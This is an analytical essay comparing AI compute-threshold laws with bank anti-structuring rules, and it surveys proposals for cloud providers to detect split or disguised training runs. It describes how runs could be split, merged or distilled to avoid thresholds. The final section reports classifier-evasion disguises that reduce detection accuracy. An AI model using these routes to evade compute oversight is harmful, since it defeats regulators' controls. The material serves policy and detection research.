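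These rules are harder to apply to merging, in which a developer trains two models separately and then combines their weights into one, with little further computation. If each model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the two runs total 1.2 × 10^26. But the state laws refer to "the original training run," and the merged model had two. A developer might call one of the original models the preceding foundation model and the merger a modification, then count only that model's run and the small amount of computation used for merging. A regulator could count both runs as computing power used to train the merged model. The European test covers activities intended to improve the model, so it more clearly includes both runs if the developer trained the two models in order to merge them.

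Models can also work together without merging. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes a system that passed a question through six openly available models, each of which could use the others' answers. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test that predicts which chatbot's answers people will prefer, although none of the six had taken 10^26 operations to train. Such a test is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities. Harned thought it unclear how compute thresholds would apply to the system. California and New York define an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system," which could arguably cover all six models working together. Illinois doesn't define the term, so the argument is harder to make there.

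In distillation, a developer uses a large model's outputs to train a smaller one. Say the large model, or teacher, has 500 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The teacher then writes a trillion tokens of text, and a student with 20 billion parameters learns from them. Writing takes only a forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token:

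| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Writing the student's training text | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Training the student | 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

The state laws clearly count only the last row toward the student. The European rule on synthetic data adds the middle row, which brings the student to about 1.1 × 10^24, still far below 10^25. Counting the first row would mean arguing that the developer trained the teacher to improve the student. That argument might succeed against a developer who built the teacher only for that purpose, but not in the ordinary case, where the teacher is itself a product.

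Harned describes a European version of this problem, in which a company could train a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP, never offer it in the EU, and sell only the student model there. Harned adds that this may not work, because compute is not the EU's only test.

New York's original RAISE Act treated a student model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The provision was narrow because the Act's duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A company that had spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model, and had trained nothing else, would have had no duties. The March amendment removed the provision, and neither California nor Illinois has one.

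A company that trains both the teacher and the student is still a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student. A company that trains only a student, using another developer's outputs, can stay outside the state laws altogether.

### Clusters and customers as units

Other rules and proposals count compute by cluster (a group of connected chips) or by customer. Splitting a training run can change the legal result under these rules, even when everyone knows all the pieces belong to one model.

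Executive Order 14110 required reports on large computing clusters as well as on models. As Harned recounts, the cluster rule applied to a single data center with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A company with a capacity of 1.2 × 10^20 in one data center had to report it, but would not have had to report the same capacity split evenly between two. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, those two data centers could together perform 10^26 operations in about 24 days.

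The order's definition of models that might assist malicious cyber activity had the same weakness. Its 10^26 threshold applied only if a single data center of that size did the training, so a run spread over two data centers could exceed 10^26 and still fall outside the definition. SB 1047 used the same networking and capacity figures but would have avoided this problem because it didn't require a single data center.

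The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers both training runs and clusters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the plan as a ban on training above a compute threshold, supported by a requirement to move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centers. A run above the threshold would remain illegal if it were split across several small clusters, because the ban applies to the whole run, but those clusters could be unmonitored. Barnett considers such distributed training one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model despite the plan. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but this would require more intrusive tracking.

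Egan and Heim's proposal counts compute by customer account. The table compares these rules for the same run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming that Egan and Heim's threshold is also 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Unit | One data center, one provider | Split between two of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Model | Over | Over |
| EU AI Act | Model | Over | Over |
| Executive Order 14110, cyber definition | Model trained in one large data center | Over | Under |
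| Egan and Heim | Customer account | Over | Under, unless the providers share information |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring rule | Cluster | Monitored | Unmonitored if both clusters are small enough, though the run is still illegal |

Lawmakers have good reasons to use the weaker units. An inspector can visit a data center, and a cloud company can read its own billing records. Neither can see a model's total compute as directly, because part of the training may have happened elsewhere or years earlier. Counting by model protects best against splitting, but it depends on information that often only the developer has.

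### Who holds the figures

The American laws require little of that information. Under SB 53, the transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, as well as the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. It does not have to give the training compute. A developer that calculates its own total as 9.5 × 10^25 operations does not have to file a report, so California receives no figure it could question.

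Under the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, large frontier developers will have to file a disclosure statement. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50 percent or more. This could help the state identify affiliates that share a training run. Banks similarly need to know who owns their business customers. But a company files only if it accepts that it is a large frontier developer. The new state office that administers the law can write further reporting rules and could use them to ask for compute estimates.

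The annual audits in the Illinois law are the first that any US law requires of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has met its duties, but a company that places itself below the threshold never has to hire one.

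Europe is in a somewhat better position because developers must include a compute estimate and explain their method when they notify the Commission. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission can also request information and evaluate models. It can therefore investigate a developer that has not notified it, but it first needs a reason to suspect that developer.

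The developer therefore adds up its own training compute, whereas a bank adds up its customer's cash transactions. SB 53 partly accounts for this problem. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the Act's definitions. Among other factors, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify which models and companies the Act covers.

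## How banks detect suspicious patterns

The one-day rule misses a customer who deposits $9,500 in cash on Monday and another $9,500 on Tuesday. According to GAO, Congress authorized the Treasury in 1992 to require a report whenever a financial institution suspected illicit activity. Unlike a currency transaction report (CTR), which a bank must file when a customer's cash total for the day exceeds the threshold, this suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on the bank's judgment.

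### The standard for suspicion

According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that someone designed one or more transactions totaling at least $5,000 to evade a reporting requirement. The same rule requires a SAR when money appears to come from crime, or when a transaction makes no sense for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

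The $5,000 minimum has no one-day window, so a bank can combine deposits made weeks apart. It is also much harder to exploit than the CTR threshold, because a customer whose suspicious deposits never total $5,000 has moved little money through that bank.

"Reason to suspect" applies even if a bank failed to notice what its own records showed. But the bank only has to report its suspicion, and investigators then establish why the customer split the cash.

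### Signs of structuring

FFIEC's manual for bank examiners lists warning signs, some of which appear at the counter. A customer may ask the teller not to file a report, hesitate to give the information it requires, or abandon a deposit after learning that the bank must file. Other signs appear only in the records, such as repeated deposits below a threshold at cash machines, or small sums paid into several accounts, then moved into one account and sent abroad. The manual also mentions a customer who visits a safe deposit box just before depositing cash in amounts at or just under $10,000.

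Suspicious behavior at the counter is better evidence of intent than the amounts and dates of deposits, because it shows that the customer knows about the report and wants to avoid it. A series of $9,000 deposits may only reflect how much a shop earns. As customers move from tellers to machines, banks lose the evidence from the counter and have to rely more on amounts and dates.

Amounts and dates produce many false alarms, even with a fairly accurate test. Suppose a bank has 100,000 accounts that regularly take in cash, and the owners of 200 are structuring. Its software flags 90 percent of those 200, and only 2 percent of the rest:

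200 × 0.90 = 180 correct alerts

99,800 × 0.02 = 1,996 false alerts

Only about one alert in twelve would involve actual structuring, so a bank that filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) for every alert would mostly be reporting honest customers. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever honest customers greatly outnumber those who structure their transactions.

### From an alert to an investigator

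At a large bank, software compares each account's transactions with set patterns and with the account's own history, and an analyst reviews the resulting alerts. For the Monday and Tuesday deposits, the analyst would check what business the customer runs, how much cash it normally takes in, and whether the amounts changed after a teller mentioned the reporting rule. If the customer owns a busy restaurant and has deposited about $9,500 a day for years, the analyst can close the alert.

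The bank can also ask the customer about the transactions, and the answer may show that the pattern is innocent. The bank must not reveal that a SAR exists. But according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may discuss the underlying facts and ask about the source of funds or the purpose of a transaction.

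If the suspicion remains, the bank generally has 30 days from first detecting the relevant facts to file a SAR, or up to 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. The report goes to FinCEN, where authorized agencies can search it alongside reports from other institutions. A SAR includes a written narrative in which the analyst can explain why the deposits seemed wrong for this customer, whereas a CTR records only the transaction and the people involved.

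Some investigators search the database for people they already suspect, while others look for new cases. The IRS, whose criminal investigators handle many structuring cases, says review teams in 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to go through SARs, CTRs and other reports and assign leads to agencies. The teams seized assets worth $385.4 million in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. That total covers all kinds of financial crime, so it doesn't measure how well banks detect structuring.

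### Connecting accounts and banks

Software can link deposits to the same person only if the bank has information identifying that person. Under rules that followed the Patriot Act of 2001, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. These checks cover the account holder, who may not be the person bringing in the cash. GAO found that some banks identify whoever makes a cash transaction, whatever the amount, while others do so only from a threshold such as $500. Three large banks collected nothing about that person for transactions below $10,000. If someone who wasn't a customer made small deposits into several accounts at one of these banks, the bank would have no name linking the deposits.

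Someone could also split $40,000 among five companies by opening an account for each and depositing $8,000 into each account on the same day. If the companies operate independently, the same-day aggregation rule doesn't add their deposits together. The bank can still find the pattern suspicious if it knows that one person owns all five. A 2016 rule therefore requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who controls it.

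FinCEN has been relaxing parts of this system. In February 2026, it exempted banks from identifying the owners again each time an existing company customer opens another account, and let them decide whether to do so based on risk, Mondaq reports. On November 17, it proposed making that relief permanent. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the proposed rule would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authority issues to people who can't get a Social Security number, in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. The rule would also state that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when other risk factors justify it.

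The Treasury's announcement, reproduced in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), describes this last change more neutrally, as a right to obtain additional information that may help reduce risk. WilmerHale sees little value in repeatedly collecting the same ownership details, but warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine why banks asked about immigration. Comments on the proposed rule are due by January 19, 2027. None of the three changes would help a bank connect its customer's deposits with deposits at another bank.

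A separate rule, final since August 2026, permanently exempts American companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN. Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, and only their non-American owners. Investigators trying to identify the owners of an American shell company therefore have more reason to rely on what its bank found out.

Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets financial institutions that register with FinCEN share information to identify money laundering or terrorist activity, with protection from lawsuits over the sharing. Participation is voluntary. If a customer deposits $9,000 at each of three unrelated banks on one day and an analyst at one bank becomes suspicious, the analyst can use section 314(b) to ask the other two about the customer. But each bank has seen only one unremarkable deposit, so perhaps none of them will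 ask.

FinCEN (2026) reports that more than 7,200 institutions were registered to share information under section 314(b) in fiscal year 2025. These and other institutions filed 65,480 SARs that mentioned section 314(b), about 1.4 percent of all SARs. This figure understates the use of section 314(b), because banks may use shared information without mentioning it, or drop a suspicion after another bank explains the activity. The low percentage still suggests that banks detect most suspicious activity from their own records.

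The government can also start the search. Under section 314(a), law enforcement agencies ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they have accounts or transactions for particular suspects. In fiscal year 2025, agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of more than nine per suspect. This works well for tracing a known suspect across many banks, but it can't find the three $9,000 deposits until investigators have a name to search for.

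### How many reports, and how useful

American institutions file more than four CTRs for every SAR. The figures below come from FinCEN.

| Fiscal year | CTRs | SARs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20.6 million | 4.3 million |
| 2023 | 20.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 4.7 million |
| 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |

According to FinCEN, the ten institutions that filed the most SARs in fiscal year 2024 submitted about 45 percent of the total.

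Structuring is a common reason for filing a SAR. GAO counted more than 900,000 mentions of structuring on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. If each mention were on a separate report, about a fifth of the SARs filed in 2023 would cite structuring. The true share may be lower, because one SAR can list several activities.

Law enforcement agencies open only a small share of CTRs. From 2014 to 2023, they used FinCEN's portal to access 5.4 percent of the 167 million CTRs filed in that period. In 2023 alone, they accessed less than 3 percent of the same reports through the portal and their internal systems combined. These counts can be too low, because an investigator can read a summary in the portal without opening the report, or too high, because a bulk download counts every report in it as accessed. Older reports have had more time to be opened, but by the end of fiscal year 2023,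 agencies had used the portal to open only 7.6 percent of those filed in 2014.

GAO's survey results were more favorable. Of the 327 agencies with direct access, 60 percent responded, and GAO estimated that 91 percent of all such agencies considered CTRs important to investigations or prosecutions. About 47 percent searched them as standard practice in every case. A large database can be useful even if investigators open few of its records. It is less clear that investigators need CTRs, since an estimated 90 percent of agencies could have used SARs instead, and 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently.

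Most of the reports that start investigations are SARs. Of the criminal investigations that the tax authority opened in fiscal year 2025, 11.7 percent originated from a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Of those, 89.3 percent came from a SAR and 9.2 percent from a CTR, so CTRs started about one in a hundred of all the investigations. CTRs appear much more often as supporting evidence. In two-thirds of all the investigations, the main subject had at least one CTR.

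Many officials told GAO that CTRs also work indirectly, because criminals change their behavior to avoid the $10,000 threshold, and that change can lead a bank to file a SAR. The number of structuring SARs gives this argument some support, and agencies accessed such SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. But nobody knows how many of those SARs described criminals rather than shopkeepers.

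### Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines

In 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced machines that counted a customer's cash and immediately credited it to an account. Australian law requires a report, similar to a CTR, on cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. The machines accepted up to 200 notes at a time, or A$20,000 in hundred-dollar notes, so a single deposit could require a report.

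A software change in late 2012 gave some deposits a new transaction code, but the bank didn't update its reporting system to recognize it. According to the case brought by AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, the bank then failed to file 53,506 reports on time between November 2012 and September 2015. The reports covered about A$625 million in cash and about 95 percent of the reportable deposits made through the machines. The deposits averaged under A$12,000, but each was large enough to require a report, so customers were not avoiding these reports by splitting their cash.

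The bank's monitoring for suspicious patterns also failed. The bank admitted that, over about three years, it had not properly monitored transactions on 778,370 accounts and had filed some suspicious matter reports late or not at all. AUSTRAC said that even when the bank suspected money laundering or structuring, it did not do enough to monitor the customers involved. The bank had also put the machines into service without the risk assessment its own program required, and took about three years to begin one. In 2018 the Federal Court approved a penalty of A$700 million, then the largest civil penalty in Australian corporate history.

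The bank's systems recorded every deposit and the rules were clear, but the link between the data and the rules did not work, and nobody checked it. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, said that the mistakes were serious but not deliberate. That fairly describes the coding error, but three years without a risk assessment suggest that the bank also gave the problem too little attention. A routine comparison of the number of large cash deposits with the number of reports would have exposed the missing reports within weeks.

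### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, and fail to file accurate CTRs. The bank and its American parent company agreed to pay about $3 billion in total. FinCEN's $1.3 billion penalty made up nearly all the civil penalties the agency reported for fiscal year 2025.

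According to the Justice Department, senior executives at TD Bank held the compliance budget flat while the bank's profits and risks grew. The bank left most check transactions and all domestic electronic transfers between accounts out of its automated monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, about 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

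One of those networks moved more than $470 million, largely by depositing cash in accounts that other people held for it. Its operator gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank filed CTRs on many of the deposits, but employees left out the name of the man who had brought in the cash. His name connected the accounts, so better aggregation wouldn't have helped without it.

After the network bought more than $1 million in bank checks with cash in one day, one employee asked how this was not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

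A duty to report suspicious activity doesn't help much if the employees who notice it can't get the bank to act. TD Bank had the rules and much of the data, but its managers were unwilling to pay for a system that used them. Its tellers saw signs that software often misses, but their warnings had little effect.

### Over-reporting and the official reply

Banks and some regulators argue that the system pushes institutions to report too much. A bank may face a large penalty for missing a suspicious customer, but pays only for the paperwork if it files an unnecessary SAR. When an analyst is unsure, filing is therefore safer for the bank, even though the report may not help investigators and may cast suspicion on an honest customer.

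GAO found similar behavior with CTRs. The law lets banks exempt certain low-risk businesses, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do so because exemptions take more time, cost more and carry greater compliance risk than filing. Banks therefore file many CTRs on gas stations and grocery stores, although investigators open these less often than most other CTRs.

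In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to interpret this as a requirement to review the customer again after each SAR. In the October 2025 guidance, FinCEN and four banking regulators said that no such requirement exists and that banks do not have to document a decision not to file a SAR.

Under the guidance, a transaction or series of transactions close to $10,000 does not require a SAR unless the bank has some further reason to suspect evasion. An analyst can therefore close the alert on the restaurant with regular $9,500 deposits. Treasury official John Hurley said when announcing the guidance that the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity," according to FinCEN.

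The guidance did not change the law. Banks must still design their programs to detect structuring, and may run software that flags deposits near the threshold. The guidance removes one excuse for defensive filing but does not change the penalties for missing a real case. The count of 4.8 million SARs for fiscal year 2025 is not evidence of whether the guidance worked, because that year ended nine days before the guidance appeared.

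Raising the thresholds would cut the volume more directly. A FinCEN analysis cited in an earlier GAO review found that doubling both thresholds would have reduced CTRs by 65 percent and SARs by 21 percent in 2018. Law enforcement agencies feared losing useful information. The median amounts on CTRs used in IRS criminal investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543, so the proposed $30,000 threshold would have eliminated at least half of those reports, unless the bank had filed them for some other reason.

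In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader change that would "fundamentally reform" the rules for anti-money-laundering programs, which combine internal controls, staff training, a compliance officer and independent testing. Under the proposal, institutions would give more attention to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In July, the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for the banks it supervises. The Fed would focus enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones, according to Morrison Foerster.

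This could give analysts more time for the suspicious cases that matter, but it could also help someone who splits cash through an account the bank considers low-risk. The distinction between technical and systemic failures may be clear only in hindsight. Commonwealth Bank's missing transaction code was a technical error, but it stopped more than 53,000 reports.

The April proposal is not yet final. On October 23, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) still described it as proposed and reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker. Institutions would have 12 months to comply after FinCEN issues a final rule under the proposal, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Another firm, Davis Polk, doubts that the current proposal would materially reduce the burden on banks.

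## Detecting split training runs

A bank can notice a suspicious series of deposits because it takes in the cash itself. Companies that rent out AI chips similarly know who is paying, which chips the customer is using and for how long. Current AI laws leave developers to add up their own training compute, so several researchers have proposed that these compute providers also count it and look for runs that a customer has split or disguised.

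### A bank's duties for cloud companies

When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced AI chips. Under the proposed scheme, a customer above the compute threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and senior managers, and the name, nationality and home address of every beneficial owner. The provider would check these details against government registries. Where relevant, it would also ask who else was renting the chips through the customer.

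Providers could usually check customers before training began, because orders for thousands of chips normally go through a sales team. For customers who add capacity gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. If they are right, a customer who stopped at 95 percent of the threshold would stand out. A $9,500 cash deposit is much weaker evidence of evasion, since many shops take in about that much cash.

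The total compute a customer rents is only a rough guide to the size of its training runs. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training run, because developers also run experiments. A company whose model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train might have rented as much as 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and would seem to have crossed a 10^26 threshold.

In their longer study, Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securing AI systems against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules. Record keeping mostly means retaining data that providers already collect for billing and maintenance. To verify a customer's description of a job, a provider would compare it with measurements such as power use and network traffic between machines. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that companies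 often collect these measurements already. A customer can give a false name or billing address, but would find it very hard to alter the number of chip-hours on the bill. Providers normally can't see a customer's code or data, and Heim and colleagues don't want to change that.

Enforcement would go further than it does for cash reporting. A bank that files a currency transaction report (CTR) still accepts the deposit. A compute provider could refuse to start a large training run until the customer proved it had notified the government, or could cut off a customer that broke the rules.

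### The Commerce Department's rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a partial version of this scheme in January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies and their foreign resellers would have to run customer identification programs, which the bureau likens to the know-your-customer rules in other industries.

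Cloud companies would also have to report some AI training. The duty would apply when a company has "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Knowledge includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable, which the government can infer from willful blindness. This duty is narrower than a bank's, which applies when the bank has reason to suspect something. The Secretary of Commerce would later set the technical parameters that determine which models count, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

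Even if it took effect, the rule would not help detect an American developer who split a training run, because it covers only foreign customers. It would also apply to every foreign cloud customer, however little they rented. Heim and colleagues cite criticism that such broad checks would do little against cyber threats while raising privacy problems and making American providers less competitive.

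The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's timeline ends with the close of the public comment period on April 29, 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The identity checks come from an order President Trump issued in January 2021, but the duty to report AI training has lost its original basis, the rescinded Executive Order 14110.

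A different Commerce rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It aims to stop companies from evading chip export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know their advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of such companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners.

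Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation), or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule adds up the units in a single data center or across several "linked data centers," which share work over a network as one system. If a Chinese company rents 8 million units at one site and 5 million at a linked site, the total is 13 million and the license requirement applies. The cluster rule in Executive Order 14110 counted only a single data center.

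The November rule measures how much capacity a customer can use at once, and does not add up FLOP over time. It applies whether the chips are training a model or running one. It would therefore miss most split training runs, but it does make some chip exporters and data centers find out who owns their customers.

### Five assumptions

Seferis and Fist describe how providers could use their records to find a split run. Their method relies on five assumptions:

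1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run the largest training jobs.
2. These companies can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without looking at code or data.
3. They can establish who each customer is.
4. They report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training a model within about 18 months.

The interviews by Heim and colleagues support the second assumption. The third is weaker than Seferis and Fist suggest. They argue that providers already collect names, card details and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information. Providers would need checks closer to those Egan and Heim propose. The fourth is still mostly a proposal. Seferis and Fist consider it technically easy but politically difficult, because the United States, the European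 Union and China would have to cooperate.

### Sorting the jobs

The method has two algorithms. The first identifies jobs that might be training by comparing each job with thresholds for total compute, speed (in operations per second), and bandwidth (the rate at which the machines can pass data to one another). Bandwidth matters because chips that train a model together normally have to exchange updates constantly.

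| What the provider finds | Classification |
|---|---|
| The customer declares the job to be training | Training |
| The job reaches all three thresholds | Training |
| The job reaches one or two thresholds | Potentially training |
| The job reaches none | Not training |

Seferis and Fist suggest a compute threshold of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in American law, so that the pieces of a split run don't escape notice. A job of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At, say, $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.4 million, so small customers wouldn't reach the threshold by accident.

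Seferis and Fist argue that adding activity to disguise a training job can't reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that the training needs, so the job would still exceed the thresholds. This is a good argument that the test won't miss large training runs, but the test does little to distinguish training from other large jobs. A company running a popular chatbot could easily exceed the speed threshold. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few companies to be large enough to cause them.

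### Adding up one customer's jobs

The second algorithm takes all of one customer's jobs that might be training and adds them up in three ways:

1. It adds jobs that run one after another.
2. It adds jobs that run at the same time, if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
3. It adds combinations of both.

If any of these totals reaches the legal compute threshold, or the combined speed is too high, the provider marks the customer for inspection.

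Suppose a customer runs five jobs in sequence, each of 3 × 10^25 operations. Each is below 10^26, but all are large enough for the first algorithm to mark as potential training. The second adds them:

5 × (3 × 10^25) = 1.5 × 10^26

The customer would in fact reach the threshold with the fourth job, at 1.2 × 10^26. Seferis and Fist's algorithm checks only running or scheduled jobs, so a provider would also need to keep records of finished jobs to catch a customer who submitted the jobs one at a time.

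The algorithm adds up compute by customer, while state and European laws count it by model. A company that trained five unrelated models with 3 × 10^25 operations each would get the same result as one that split a single training run into five jobs of that size, even though each unrelated model was well below 10^26. To distinguish the two cases, an inspector would have to find out whether each job continued from the model the previous one produced.

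The speed test works even before the total becomes large. Seferis and Fist want to set the speed limit so low that nobody could train a frontier model within three or four years without exceeding it. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so for a run of 10^26 operations the limit would be:

10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second

A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second, eleven times the limit, and the provider could see this on the first day. The speed test also helps when a customer moves from one provider to the next. If the five jobs ran at five providers for 30 days each, each provider would see only about 3 × 10^25 operations, but it would also see a speed of 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second. Heim and colleagues also recommend measuring speed to detect customers who train a model in stages at different providers.

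Someone could still train slowly enough to stay under the limit. Seferis and Fist accept this because the field would have moved on by the time the model was ready. How long a developer would wait depends on how fast AI is improving. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an existing formula for the longest worthwhile training run:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

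T is the time in years, and the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI. When these rates are high, a developer does better to wait for cheaper chips or better methods and then train faster. At current rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman estimates that T would be about two years under a treaty that slowed AI progress sharply, such as the one Scher and colleagues propose. That is longer than Seferis and Fist assume, but a run of 10^26 operations over two years would still need about 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second, which is above the limit.

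The limit is low for ordinary large customers, though. About 2,600 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would reach it. Many companies that run finished models for the public would need an inspection, or at least a standing explanation on file.

For jobs that run in parallel, the main evidence is the data they exchange. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. If the jobs exchanged updates of that size a million times, they would send 800 million gigabytes. Cutting that a thousandfold would still leave 800,000 gigabytes, far more than most training jobs should send outside their own cluster. Seferis and Fist add that the exchanges would come at regular intervals, which makes them easier to recognize.

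Seferis and Fist support these claims by reasoning from their assumptions. They didn't test either algorithm on real or simulated jobs, so they don't estimate how many split runs the method would catch or how many ordinary customers it would flag.

### Linking accounts and providers

The second algorithm starts with the identity of one customer. If a company rents chips through three subsidiaries and the provider treats them as unrelated, the algorithm will produce three separate totals. The provider needs to know who owns each subsidiary before it can add their jobs together, much as a bank needs to know who owns the companies that deposit cash with it.

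When the accounts are at different providers, somebody has to combine the records. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers use coded identifiers in place of customers' legal names. This protects privacy, but records can be matched only if the same customer gets the same code everywhere, so someone must first verify the customer's identity. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

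Egan and Heim suggest that Congress could give legal protection to providers that share information, as section 314(b) does for banks. They also take some reassurance from a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a list of who is renting large amounts of compute is more commercially sensitive than a warning about a computer virus, because it could reveal a competitor's plans.

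If computing providers reported every job above 10^24 operations to a central body, it could add up the pieces of a 10^26 run, unless the pieces were too small to be reported. FinCEN can't do this with its CTR database, which has no record of three $9,000 deposits at three banks. The equivalent rule for cash would require a report on every transaction above $100. That would overwhelm shops and banks with paperwork, as the $200 order at the Mexican border began to do, but far fewer customers run jobs of 10^24 operations, which cost about a million dollars.

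A central body would still miss jobs at providers that didn't take part. A developer could also move to a country with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

### Recognizing training from a chip's readings

A provider that is better at recognizing training could inspect fewer customers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training and then tried to defeat it. The classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power draw, temperature and the amount of memory in use. None of them reveals the customer's code, data or model.

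Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were inference, and 185 were other tasks such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chips were doing.

The classifier is a random forest that combines the results of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a job by a series of tests on the readings. Power use is a helpful signal because the backward pass makes training take about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A developer can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it.

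The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. It also worked well on types of GPU that were new to it, as long as nobody had disguised the jobs.

Disguised jobs were harder to detect. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari developed new disguises and retrained the classifier on them, after which it caught every disguise it had already seen. They tested it on unfamiliar disguises by leaving one family at a time out of the training data. Average accuracy was 95.2 percent for disguises that didn't rely on inside knowledge of the classifier, but fell to between 43 and 87 percent for those designed by someone who had studied its inner workings. A provider would therefore have to keep the classifier's details secret and update it often. Banks have a similar reason to keep their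 monitoring rules confidential.

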